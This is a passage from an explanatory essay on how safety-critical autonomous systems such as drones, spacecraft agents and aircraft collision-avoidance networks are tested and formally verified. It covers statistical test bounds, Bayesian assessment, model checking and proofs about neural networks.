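This is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. To measure the death rate to within 20%, testers would need to observe (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, where 1.96 is the usual multiplier for 95% confidence. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Safer cars would need even longer, since deaths would be rarer. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles for human drivers, so about four million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers. Larger fleets now cover such distances much faster, but their commercial miles come after deployment.

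### An update, a new city, an adversary

The bound assumes that the trials are independent, that the system stays the same, and that the tests follow the operational profile, which is how often each kind of situation occurs in real use.

A software update breaks the second of these assumptions. If engineers retrain a network after 3,000 flights, those flights tested a different policy, and the count restarts at zero unless the engineers can argue that the new version is at least as reliable. The same applies to repairs. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program, and that gaining confidence in the repair from operation requires running the program for a long time again.

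Moving to a new city changes the operational profile. Suppose the drone fails on one in ten flights with severe gusts and never otherwise. If such gusts occur on one flight in 10,000, it fails once in 100,000 flights. On a coastal route with gusts on one flight in 100, it fails once in 1,000. The failure rate is a hundred times higher even though the software has not changed, and this increase could not be seen in the data from the old flights.

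Independence can fail even when nothing changes. If the drone makes its 3,000 flights on 30 days, and the day's weather determines whether it copes, the evidence is closer to 30 trials than to 3,000, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 10%. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculated that if an assessor has some doubt about independence and takes the worst case consistent with that doubt, confidence in the system rises for a while as successes accumulate, then falls towards zero. It falls because a very long run of successes may be a sign of persistently easy conditions, in which even an unreliable system would succeed.

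An adversary undermines both the independence assumption and the operational profile. The fault in the drone's priority rule appears when the link fails while airport A is out of range and another airport is still within reach. That might happen by chance on one flight in a million. Someone with a radio jammer who knows about the fault can make it happen on every flight, and one success makes the next more likely. Ordinary flights, however many, can't establish an upper limit on how often such an attack will work.

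### Estimating the chance of something new

The profile also contains situations that the testers have not yet met. Their total probability sounds impossible to estimate, but there is a simple method, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is

N₁ / N,

where N is the number of observations so far and N₁ is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once.

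Suppose engineers sort 1,000 drone flights by the most unusual event on each. Nothing unusual happened on 940 of them. Another 48 had events of ten kinds, such as a brief loss of the link, each of which occurred at least twice. The remaining 12 each had an event that occurred only once, such as a crane on the approach or a rescue helicopter over the motorway. The estimated chance that the next flight will have a kind of event not yet in the log is the share of flights with these one-time events, 12/1,000, or about 1.2%.

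This works because a flight picked at random from the log is of a kind not seen in the other 999 only if that kind occurred once. That is true of 12 of the 1,000 flights.

The estimate depends on how finely people sort events into kinds. If "rescue helicopter at dusk" counts separately from "rescue helicopter by day", more kinds will have occurred exactly once and the estimate will rise. The estimate leaves out events that the sensors never recorded. If no kind has occurred exactly once, the estimate is zero, which is too optimistic. The engineers can then freeze their list of kinds and fly another 1,000 flights. If nothing new appears, the same 3/n rule would put the chance of a new kind below 0.3% per flight, with 95% confidence.

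A new situation does not always lead to failure. But if the drone crashed in only one in a thousand new situations, a 1.2% chance of meeting one on each flight would still produce about one crash in 80,000 flights, far more than one in a billion. This would be true whether the drone followed a script or a network.

### Credit for prior evidence

Bayesian assessors respond to these large numbers by taking into account what engineers knew before the test. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a system fails no more than once in 10⁹ hours, and thinks that otherwise it fails once in 10,000 hours. The system then runs for 30,000 hours without a failure. At the higher failure rate, it would have only a 5% chance of running that long without failing, so her confidence in the lower rate rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05), or 99.4%. The prior knowledge seems to let 30,000 hours of testing support a claim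 that would otherwise need three billion.

Her confidence rose almost entirely because of what she assumed about the bad system. If she had assumed a failure rate of one in 10⁸ hours instead, the bad system would almost certainly have passed the test too, and her confidence would have stayed at 90%. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) warn in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that when there are few or no failures, the conclusions depend heavily on such assumptions and may be dangerously unsound.

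They therefore use conservative Bayesian inference, which goes back to work such as Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues' *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). The assessor states only the beliefs she can defend, and the calculation makes the least favourable assumption about the rest. If she can defend only her 90%, the calculation places the other 10% just above one failure in 10⁹ hours, which testing can hardly distinguish from one in 10⁹. Testing helps her more if she makes a weaker claim than the one she believes. To be 95% confident of no more than one failure in 10⁸ hours, she needs about 83 million hours without a failure, compared with 300 million if she had no prior evidence. That would still take a thousand aircraft more than nine years. The saving can matter more for less extreme requirements, and *Safety Case Templates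 for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that relatively high prior confidence could reduce road testing to a feasible amount.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows how much the unstated details matter. In one example, the claim is that software has a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands. An assessor who considers every failure probability between 0 and 1 equally likely needs to see 4,602 successful demands to support that claim. If she has the same beliefs but states only the total probability for each of three ranges, and assumes the worst case within each range, she needs about 39,000 to 47,000, depending on where she draws the ranges.

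Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper studies a monitor that allows or stops a driverless car's planned manoeuvres. The monitor can wrongly accept a manoeuvre or wrongly refuse one, but a log may record only that it failed. The distinction matters more after a failure. An assessor who ignores it regains confidence after one failure if the monitor then works well for long enough, but an assessor who accounts for it may find that no amount of further success is enough. Confidence can recover if earlier evidence shows that each kind of error has at least some small minimum probability, but in one of the paper's cases this takes about a thousand times as many decisions as the cruder analysis suggests. A calculation meant to be cautious can therefore be too optimistic if a self-checking system's log omits the type of error.

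The paper also describes using these methods for staged deployment. A few vehicles enter service first, so a wrong judgement would expose few people, and their safe operation supports a larger release. This is a reasonable response to a shortage of evidence, but it means some of the evidence will arrive after deployment.

### Making rare events common

Simulation offers a different reply. In importance sampling, engineers deliberately make dangerous conditions common and then correct for having done so.

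Suppose strong headwinds occur on one drone flight in 10,000, the link fails on one in 1,000, and the two are independent. Both occur together on one flight in ten million. The engineers run 1,000 simulated flights in which each condition has a 50% chance, so about 250 flights have both. The drone crashes on 50 of them and on no others. Each crash receives a weight equal to the real probability of its conditions divided by their probability in the simulation:

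(1/10,000 × 1/1,000) / (1/2 × 1/2) = 4 × 10⁻⁷.

The estimated crash rate is 50 × 4 × 10⁻⁷ / 1,000, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ per flight. At that rate, ordinary sampling would take an average of 50 million flights to produce one crash.

The method no longer requires billions of trials, but engineers must know the real probabilities. If the storms that bring headwinds also disrupt the radio, so that the link fails on one windy flight in ten, the true crash rate is a hundred times higher than the estimate, and the simulation would not reveal the error. The simulator must also reproduce the crash correctly, and the engineers must give every dangerous combination a reasonable chance of appearing. If the drone also crashes when a motor overheats, but no simulated motor ever overheats, the estimate will leave out those crashes.

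A refinement called the cross-entropy method reduces the guesswork by running the simulation in rounds, each shifted towards the conditions that produced failures or near failures in the previous one. Salako and Muhammad cite applications of both techniques to complete driving systems, but note that such approaches typically need a validated model or detailed data. Other search methods look for any failure without estimating how often it would occur.

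### The same bound for a script and a network

The statistics alone give no reason to trust a script more than an optimised table or a neural network, because the formula n ≈ ln(1/a)/p does not depend on how the system makes its decisions. Three thousand failure-free flights support the same claim about all three, and an update or change of route would undermine that claim in each case.

A script is easier to assure than a learned policy when engineers use what they know of its structure. For the drone's five rules, one test is enough to check each of the 48 equivalence classes. Suppose the 18 faulty classes together occur on one flight in a million. Testers who relied only on the number of flights would need about three million for a 95% chance of meeting one of these faults, whereas testers who read the rules can find them all in 48 tests. After a correct repair, they can repeat those tests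 to show that the faults are gone. A network with continuous inputs has no such classes, so its testers have to rely on the number of flights unless someone can prove how it behaves across whole regions of its inputs.

But knowing the script's rules doesn't let testers rule out errors in the drone's estimates, its model of the world or its list of foreseen conditions. For those errors, they also have to count flights, and they need the same 3/p failure-free flights for 95% confidence.

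## Proofs about scripted decision rules

A proof can cover every case that a stated model allows, including every order of events, whereas a test covers only one case. Engineers usually prove that a script meets a requirement by model checking, in which a program works out every situation that can arise from a starting point and checks each one against the requirement. Model checking can find faults that never show up when testers try one situation at a time.

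### A conflict, a gap and a loop

Suppose a drone follows a shorter script than the cargo drone's:

- Link rule: if the link is lost, return home.
- Battery rule: if the remaining flight time is below an eight-minute reserve, land at the nearest site.
- Boundary rule: if a no-fly boundary is near, turn back.

The drone has flown around a wind farm whose airspace is closed. The straight lines from the drone to its home and to the nearest landing site both cross the wind farm.

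An engineer first describes the drone by its state, meaning the values of everything the rules depend on. In this case, the state consists of whether the drone is in open air or near the boundary, whether the link is up or lost, whether the drone is on its planned route, and how much flight time is left, from 24 minutes down to zero in steps of two. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 13 = 104 possible states in flight. The engineer then lists the possible moves between states. Each move takes two minutes, during which the link may fail, recover or stay as it is.

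The checker starts with the drone on its route, lists every state that could come next, then every state that could follow those, and continues until no new states appear. Over twelve moves the link can have 2¹² = 4,096 different histories, but many of them lead to the same state, and the checker stores and explores each state only once. It can therefore cover every sequence of events without running them one by one. When a state breaks the requirement, the checker prints the path that led there, which is called a counterexample.

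To find conflicts, the engineer requires that at most one rule applies at a time. The checker returns a counterexample in which the link fails, the drone heads for home, and it reaches the boundary with the link still lost. The link rule then sends it forward while the boundary rule sends it back. Two or more rules apply in four of the eight combinations of the three conditions, and all four can occur. The engineer resolves these conflicts by ranking the boundary rule first, the battery rule second and the link rule last.

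To find gaps, the engineer checks whether the drone always has an instruction. On its route, it follows the mission plan. But if the link fails and then recovers after the drone has left its route for home, none of the three rules applies and the drone has no instruction. The engineer adds a default instruction to rejoin the route.

Each of the eight combinations now leads to exactly one action, so a tester who tried all eight would find nothing wrong. The remaining fault appears only over time. The engineer requires that if the link fails, the drone eventually lands:

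□(link lost → ◇ landed),

where □ means "at all future moments" and ◇ means "at some future moment". The checker prints this counterexample:

| Minutes since link loss | Place | Flight time left | Rule in force | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Open air | 24 | Link | Fly home |
| 2 | Boundary | 22 | Boundary | Turn back |
| 4 to 18 | Alternating | 20 to 6 | Link, boundary | Fly home, turn back |
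| 20 | Open air | 4 | Battery | Fly to nearest site |
| 22 | Boundary | 2 | Boundary | Turn back |
| 24 | Open air | 0 | None | None |

In a finite model, a requirement that something eventually happens can fail in two ways. Either the run ends before it happens, as it does here when the battery is empty, or the run returns to an earlier state and can repeat the same steps forever. If the engineer had left the battery out of the model, the drone would have been in the same state after four minutes as at the start, and the checker would have reported the cycle.

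The ranking that settled the conflict also made the loop possible. If the link rule had come first, the drone would have flown into the closed airspace instead. A better repair is to plan a route home around the park. The engineer then runs all three checks again.

### Proving what a system believes

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, avoid having to model the surroundings in this way. Their agents are programs that hold explicit beliefs and goals and choose among written plans. Each plan has a trigger, a condition and a list of actions. A belief, such as "thruster x is broken", may be false.

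A conventional safety requirement is □¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues replace it with □B¬bad, where B means "the agent believes". They aim to prove that the agent never deliberately chooses something it believes to be unsafe. They state explicitly that such guarantees cover the system's decisions, not the effects of those decisions in the world.

The checker runs the agent's actual program rather than a simplified copy. Whenever the program reads sensor data, the checker tries every combination of the inputs the engineers listed, however unlikely. In a cruise-control example, these combinations included reports that the driver was braking and accelerating at once, which a broken sensor might produce.

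In one small example, a rescue robot searches a grid of nine squares for a survivor. The checker proved that the robot believes it can leave only if it also believes that it has found the survivor or that the area is empty. To prove that the robot actually finds the survivor, the researchers had to assume that its sensor readings are correct, that it moves where it intends to, and that the survivor stays still. The proof fails without the last assumption because the robot and a moving survivor might keep missing each other. The method includes such assumptions in the theorem, so readers can see and dispute them.

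The researchers also checked software that steers satellites into formation. Its developers had already tested it in simulation and on a physical test rig, with deliberate faults. The checker still exposed missing plans. In one case, news of a broken thruster arrived after the satellite had abandoned its manoeuvre, and in another a repaired thruster broke again. The researchers added plans for both. The checks varied greatly in size:

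| What the checker examined | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One satellite, no thruster failures | 33 | 10 s |
| One satellite, one thruster may fail | 2,890 | 7 min |
| Leader moving four satellites from a square to a line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min |
| One satellite, any of three thrusters may fail | 16,609 | 1 h 19 min |

The last check established only that, if planning succeeds, the satellite ends up believing either that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken. The researchers also wanted to prove that a satellite with repairable faults would come to believe it was holding its position. They proved this for one thruster, but with three the problem became too large to build in a reasonable time.

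The cruise-control agent shows that a proof about beliefs does not guarantee that the beliefs are true. The checker proved that the car accelerates, whether by its own choice or the driver's, only when it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front. The formula for that distance came from an earlier proof by other researchers, and Dennis and colleagues assume that the car calculates it correctly. Suppose the calculation left out the distance the car covers before its brakes take effect. At 30 metres per second with a one-second delay, the gap would be 30 metres too short. The car would still accelerate only when it believed this was safe, so the theorem would remain true. Similarly, a range check that ignores headwinds could give an agent a false belief without invalidating a proof about its beliefs.

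### The Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

In May 1999, NASA gave control of its spacecraft Deep Space 1 to a program called the Remote Agent. Its planner drew up activities, its executive carried them out, and a third component diagnosed faults. None of these was a learned policy. The executive ran several tasks concurrently, meaning the computer switched between them at moments the programmers did not control.

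Two years earlier, a NASA team had checked part of the executive with a model checker called SPIN (Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*). SPIN turns a requirement into a small machine that accepts only runs that violate the requirement, then searches for a run that the machine accepts. The team spent 12 person-weeks reducing about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model, and about one more week checking it. SPIN explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states in at most 20 seconds, far faster than the satellite checks. But it examined only the simplified model, and the team did not prove that the simplification preserved every error.

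The team checked two requirements. Before ending, a task had to release everything it had reserved, and if a condition that tasks relied on failed, those tasks eventually had to stop. The team found five errors. One violated the first requirement, three violated the second, and one only made the program repeat some work. The developers acknowledged that testing would probably have missed these errors.

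One of the errors was in a task that watches for changes on the spacecraft. The task compares two counters to see whether anything has changed. If nothing has, it sleeps until a signal wakes it. But a change can occur after the comparison and before the task falls asleep. The signal then arrives too early to wake the task, which stays asleep when it should be handling a problem. The team suggested fixing this with a critical section, a stretch of code that the computer must finish without switching to another task.

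The Remote Agent took control on Monday 17 May at 11:04. By about 7:00 the next morning, controllers could see that it had failed to switch off the ion engine on schedule. In *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, the project team's own account, Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999) trace this failure to a missing critical section in the executive. Two tasks were deadlocked, each waiting for an event that only the other could supply. According to Havelund and colleagues, the error had the same form as the one from 1997 but was in a different part of the executive.

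Ground tests had not revealed the error. Nayak and colleagues report that the same race between tasks had occurred thousands of times on the ground without this result, and Havelund and colleagues mention more than 300 hours of system-level testing. The tests did find many other bugs, over 800 in six months according to Nayak and colleagues, but 100 to 200 in 18 months according to Havelund and colleagues. An error that depends on a rare order of events, as this one did, can go undetected through extensive testing that finds many other bugs.

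Model checking had missed the error because nobody had applied it to the faulty code, which programmers wrote after the 1997 work had ended. That work was a trial of the technique. The team was not asked to check the whole executive and did not have the resources to do so.

After the failure, Havelund's group tested whether model checking could have caught it. Over one weekend, some members read the code and extracted about 700 suspicious lines, and others built a model from them and found the deadlock. This is weaker evidence than a discovery before the flight would have been, because the group already knew that something had gone wrong in the communication between the planner and the executive, and several members recognised the pattern from 1997. The experiment shows that a checker can confirm such an error quickly once people know roughly where to look.

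The project team had a repair ready within a day, but the mission's managers refused to send it to the spacecraft because it had not been tested enough. They judged the error unlikely to recur in a six-hour run that Friday, and the Remote Agent completed its remaining objectives with the fault still in place.

### The effort behind a proof

*Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System* (Brat, Bushnell and colleagues, 2015) examines the autopilot and control logic in a NASA simulator of a mid-size airliner. Nobody had written requirements for it, so the team derived 20 from aviation regulations and Boeing 737 training manuals. The study took about three person-months, of which the proofs took only 0.2. The team spent more time writing precise requirements, stating assumptions about the physics, and preparing the model and tools.

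Several requirements failed at first. The pilot's manual inputs did not override the autopilot on all three axes, and the altitude controller produced output even when it was switched off. Both faults arose because the model was incomplete, so they are weak evidence about errors in finished aircraft software. Two of the requirements also conflicted. One required climb-angle control to engage whenever the pilot selected it, while the other required the altitude system to take over near the target altitude. The drone's link and boundary rules had the same kind of conflict, but it was in the program rather than in the requirements.

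After corrections, Brat and colleagues proved every requirement except three that concerned parts missing from the model, such as the spoilers. The checker could not complete six of the proofs until people broke them into smaller claims about individual components. The team proved only that the software sends a command in the right direction when the aircraft is told to climb. They relied on aerospace experts to confirm that the aircraft would respond.

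### From proof to assurance case

A regulator needs to know how a proof supports the claim that the whole system is safe, and an assurance case sets out that argument. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to keep the proofs and the assurance case consistent with each other. Its example is a robot that inspects a nuclear store. The robot visits four points in order, avoids forbidden zones and ends its mission if the battery runs low. A separate safety controller slows the robot when radiation reaches a warning level and stops it at a critical level.

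One checker examined all 209 states of the safety controller and proved that it can't deadlock and that its behaviour is fully determined by its inputs. A second checker, PRISM, calculates probabilities, such as the chance that the robot enters a forbidden zone. When an engineer saves a changed list of requirements, the researchers' software runs PRISM again and rebuilds the argument, making one claim for each requirement and citing the PRISM result as evidence. Engineers still have to link the first checker's results by hand. The robot is an illustrative example, and the parts of the scheme for updating the argument during operation are still proposals.

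Keeping the argument up to date doesn't ensure that each formula means what its description claims. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe one requirement as a guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers caution mode. Their formula is

P ≥ 1 [F (rad = 1 & sw = 1)],

where F means the same as ◇. It requires that the robot is certain to be in caution mode, at some moment, while the radiation is at the warning level. A robot could ignore several warnings and still satisfy this by obeying a later one. A robot that obeyed every warning would violate it if some missions met no such radiation. The description calls for a formula more like □(warning → ◇ caution). If an assurance case paired the description with the formula's result, it would claim something that the checker had not established.

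### How far scripts are verifiable

In *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, Luckcuck (2021) argues that decisions based on explicit rules and logic are easier to inspect and verify than those made by neural networks, and recommends such rules for high-level decisions in safety-critical systems. The examples here support this argument when the rules have a manageable number of states and the requirement is explicit. Those conditions matter more than whether a person wrote the rules. For example, Brat and colleagues mention applying probabilistic verification to ACAS X, whose table was not written by hand.

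Scripts can also fail to meet these conditions, often because of timing. To keep the satellite problem small, Dennis and colleagues assumed that reasoning takes no time and that new information arrives only when the agent acts. The Remote Agent failed because an event arrived while a task was still checking whether to sleep. A check that relied on these assumptions would miss such a fault, even if it covered every state in its model. The drone model has the same weakness because it moves in two-minute steps and leaves out anything that begins and ends within a step.

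The number of rules also limits proofs, because the states multiply with each added condition. Even if people can read each rule, the rules may combine in more ways than anyone can check. The Remote Agent's planner worked from explicit constraints, but Nayak and colleagues considered it impossible to generate all its possible plans. They identified 25 moments at which a new plan would change its structure, and tested the planner at, near and between them. These tests revealed two more bugs and showed that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5% of possible starting times. Tests covering every pair of values could not reliably find another problem, which depended on a relation between three durations.

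A checker also explores only the events in its model, so a proof does not cover the rescue helicopters if the engineer left them out.

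## Proofs about learned policies, with aircraft collision avoidance as the main case

The cargo drone has no rule for a rescue helicopter in its path, but engineers have worked for decades on keeping two aircraft apart. They have used hand-written rules, an optimised table and neural networks, which makes it possible to compare what people can prove about each.

The hand-written rules belong to the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which dates from the 1970s and tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, credit it with preventing several collisions. Two aircraft still collided over Überlingen in 2002, after both had received TCAS instructions and one crew had obeyed an air traffic controller instead. A proof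 that the instructions are safe would apply only to crews who follow them.

ACAS X, the newer system, looks up its instructions in an optimised table. Its designers gave near collisions a large negative value and alerts a small negative value, so it issues an alert only when the alert is worth the distraction. The version for drones, ACAS Xu, orders turns instead of climbs and descents. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020), the ACAS Xu tables take up more than two gigabytes, too much for older aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks, each with six layers of 50 units, to reproduce an early version of the tables in about a thousandth of the space. These networks are learned policies, although they learned from table entries and not by trial and error.

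### Safe regions for the table

Checking the ACAS X table entry by entry is impractical. Cleaveland and colleagues count 29,212,664 regions between its grid points, which produce at least half a trillion cases. Earlier researchers instead used the physics of flight to work out when each instruction is safe.

Take an aircraft in level flight with an intruder approaching head-on at the same altitude, so that the gap closes at 1,000 feet per second. ACAS X is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Suppose it tells the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity, about 8.04 feet per second squared, which is the least that the model allows. The aircraft reaches its climb rate after 3.1 seconds, and from then on its height gain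 after t seconds is

h(t) = 25t − 25² / (2 × 8.04).

This reaches 100 feet at t = 5.55 seconds. Until then the intruder must stay more than 500 feet away horizontally, so the instruction is safe if the aircraft start more than about 500 + 5.55 × 1,000 = 6,050 feet apart. If the pilot takes five seconds to react, they must start more than about 11,050 feet apart. Because t can take any value, the result holds at every instant of the flight.

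A safe region is the same calculation with variables instead of specific numbers, so it covers all speeds, climb rates and accelerations at once, including cases where the pilot climbs harder than the instruction requires. If every permitted way of following an instruction keeps the aircraft inside the region, the instruction is safe. The theorem still holds when the designers change the table, so engineers only have to compare the new entries with it.

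A table entry can fail the comparison without being faulty, because the simplest regions require a single instruction to keep the aircraft safe forever, whereas ACAS X can give a stronger one a few seconds later. More elaborate regions allow for this by letting the aircraft follow one instruction for a limited time and then another.

Kheterpal, Tang and Jeannin (2022), in *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners*, estimate that the proof took "on the order of hundreds of hours" of human work in the theorem prover KeYmaera X. Part of that time went into translating the definition of a safe region into a form that an onboard computer can check. The natural definition requires the aircraft to be far enough apart at every moment, but a computer cannot check infinitely many moments. It needs a list of inequalities instead, and somebody has to prove that the list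 is equivalent to the definition.

Kheterpal and colleagues automated the search for those inequalities. They draw a rectangle around the aircraft and trace the paths of its corners, which form most of the edge of the unsafe region. Their program produces the general formula for the ACAS X example in 0.57 seconds, but not yet a proof that a theorem prover can check. In *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, Prebet and Platzer (2026) shortened a related step, the transfer of the safety theorem from the natural definition to the inequalities, from more than 200 proof commands to 16.

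The earlier proofs assumed that the intruder flies in a straight line. Cleaveland and colleagues treat the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently, where the intruder may get in the way, perhaps out of confusion. They prove that a safe manoeuvre always exists if the aircraft start in the right region and the intruder's acceleration stays below a limit. The limit is necessary because escape from a more agile aircraft can't be guaranteed. Proving that a safe manoeuvre exists is also weaker than proving that every manoeuvre that obeys the instruction is safe.

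### How a solver examines a network

A theorem about the table does not carry over to networks that only approximate it. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) built two open-source systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X, one for climbs and descents and one for turns. Their networks chose the same action as the table 94.9% of the time in the first system and 97.9% in the second. The disagreements may be harmless, but one could lead to a collision, so engineers need a proof about the networks themselves.

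The networks use the common type of unit, which outputs max(0, z) for a weighted sum z. A tiny example shows how a solver deals with them. Let x be the distance to the intruder, between 0 and 2 miles, and suppose the network's score for turning exceeds its score for continuing by

y = 0.5 + max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1).

The engineer wants to prove that the drone turns at every distance in this range, which means that y is always positive. The solver looks for a counterexample, a value of x for which y is zero or less.

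The solver can begin by working out limits for each unit separately. The output of max(0, x) lies between 0 and 2, and that of max(0, x − 1) between 0 and 1, which would allow y to be as low as −0.5. This bound is too loose to complete the proof, because it combines two extremes that never occur at the same distance. The solver therefore splits the problem into cases. Since x is never negative, max(0, x) is x. If x is at most 1, the other unit outputs 0 and y = 0.5 + x, which is at least 0.5. If x is at least 1, that unit outputs x − 1 and y is 1.5. Neither case contains a counterexample, so the proof is complete.

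Within each case, all the equations are linear, and computers solve linear problems efficiently. Reluplex, a solver Katz and colleagues published in 2017, extends the standard simplex algorithm for linear problems to networks with these units. The tool ReluVal carries formulas rather than plain numbers through the network, so it can account for both units depending on the same x. It also splits the input range into smaller pieces when its limits are too loose.

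These proofs are difficult because there are so many cases. Each of the 300 units in an ACAS Xu network may be on or off, which gives 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Solvers can skip most of them when the limits show that a unit is always on or always off, as with max(0, x) above.

Katz and colleagues proved that the general verification problem is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network, but a method that always found one quickly would also give a fast way to solve many other problems for which none is known.

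One member of this family is the logic puzzle in which each variable is true or false and a list of conditions, such as "a or b or not c", must all hold. A network can encode the puzzle, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For an input a between 0 and 1, the expression

a − max(0, 2a − 1)

is zero only when a is exactly 0 or 1, so it tests whether the input is a proper truth value. The condition "a or b or not c" becomes

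1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − (1 − c)),

which is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it fails. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes every test 0 and every condition 1. A solver that could always decide quickly whether such an input exists could therefore solve every puzzle of this type.

The result concerns the worst case, and particular networks may be much easier to verify. In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) took 2,662,704 ACAS Xu inputs with known correct answers and grouped neighbouring inputs that shared an answer. They then used Reluplex to check whether a network gave that answer throughout the region around each group. They proved that it did for 125 regions and ruled out particular wrong answers for another 52. They also found inputs for which the network ordered a strong right turn when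 it should have ordered nothing.

Such a proof partly makes up for testers' inability to read a policy's rules. A proved region is an equivalence class, so one test inside it represents all the others. But 177 regions do not cover every situation a drone might encounter.

### Why a correct answer does not keep aircraft apart

One of the original requirements for the ACAS Xu networks is that the network orders a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. A network could meet this requirement without helping the drone avoid the intruder. For example, it could order a strong left turn of 3 degrees per second and, one second later, a strong right turn at the same rate. Both orders satisfy the requirement, but after two seconds the drone is back on its original heading and the intruder is still ahead.

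The requirement concerns a single input and output, while a collision depends on a long series of them and on how the aircraft move in between. Aviation developers normally derive an exact specification for each piece of software from the safety requirements for the whole aircraft, then show that the software meets it. Clavière and colleagues argue that writing a fuller requirement in this way does not work for a network, because its intended behaviour is usually defined by examples. They and several other groups therefore examine the network and aircraft together as a closed loop.

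### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the 45 networks prevent collisions at all the speeds they were designed for, which are 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the drone and up to 1,200 for the intruder. They assumed that the sensors are perfect, the drone follows each instruction immediately and exactly, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. Real conditions are harder, so a system that fails under these assumptions is not safe in general.

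Every second, the system chooses one of the 45 networks according to the previous instruction (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft are at the same altitude (nine possibilities). That network receives five numbers: the intruder's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs an instruction to make a weak or strong turn to either side, or not to turn.

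Bak and Tran changed this system only by rounding the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the network, at first to steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. All states that round to the same values then receive the same instruction, so a single run of the network shows what it does in all of them. The rounded system behaves like a large lookup table, so it can be checked without analyzing the network's units.

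The search runs backwards from collisions because they occupy a small part of the space of possible encounters. Bak and Tran divided the collision states into 1,267,200 small sets by position, speeds, heading, previous instruction and whether the aircraft were already at the same altitude. For each set, their program calculates exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the drone's last turn. It runs the networks on the rounded states in that area and discards those in which the drone would have received a different instruction. It then goes back another second from the remaining states.

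If no states remain, the drone can't reach that set of collisions. If the search reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, it has found a complete route to a collision, because the system only starts giving instructions within that distance. Such a route might exist only because of the rounding, so Bak and Tran replay it with the original networks. If the aircraft miss each other in the replay, Bak and Tran round in finer steps and search again. They prove that this process eventually either shows that the rounded system is safe or finds a collision in the original one.

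It found collisions in the original system, usually within a minute. In one, a slow drone starts to turn as soon as a fast intruder comes into range but can't get out of the way in time. A longer range might solve that. In a more worrying case, the intruder comes from behind, and the drone is already moving away from the intruder's path when the system orders a turn that brings it back. Without the system, the aircraft would have missed each other.

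A third collision took 159 seconds to develop, with the intruder flying at only 390 feet per second. The angle to an intruder directly behind the drone is both +180 and −180 degrees, so when an intruder crosses behind the drone, the network's angle input jumps from one end of its range to the other. This happened a few seconds before the collision, and the instruction switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. Bak and Tran consider the jump a strong candidate for the cause.

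Random simulation can find some of these cases too. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million random encounters with the aircraft at the same altitude and another 150 million with the altitude difference shrinking. Collisions occurred about once in 88,000 encounters in the first group and once in 21 million in the second. A tester would need to run about 64 million encounters of the second type for a 95% chance of seeing at least one collision. Nearly all the simulated collisions involved a slow drone and a fast intruder. In the second group, the fastest drone that collided was flying at no more than 343 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

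The original developers had simulated 1.5 million encounters with realistic manoeuvres and sensor errors, and judged the system by how much it reduced the number of near collisions. A system can do well on that measure and still cause some collisions. When a collision occurred in those simulations, it was also unclear whether sensor errors or the networks had caused it, whereas with perfect sensors only the system's design can be at fault.

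Bak and Tran then looked for conditions under which they could prove safety, and succeeded by restricting the drone's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and rounding positions to 250 feet and speeds to 50 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors. Those speeds are about 590 to 710 knots, faster than airliners normally cruise, so the proof applies to few drones.

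The theorem applies only to the rounded system, so an operator who wanted to rely on it would have to install the rounding in the aircraft. Bak and Tran suggest doing this because rounding works for a network of any size and usually reduces performance only slightly. Their program also checks for collisions only once a second, so it could miss two aircraft closing at 2,400 feet per second, which can cross the 1,000-foot circle in less than half a second. This gap in the proof does not affect the collisions they found, and they say established methods could close it.

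### Two systems that passed

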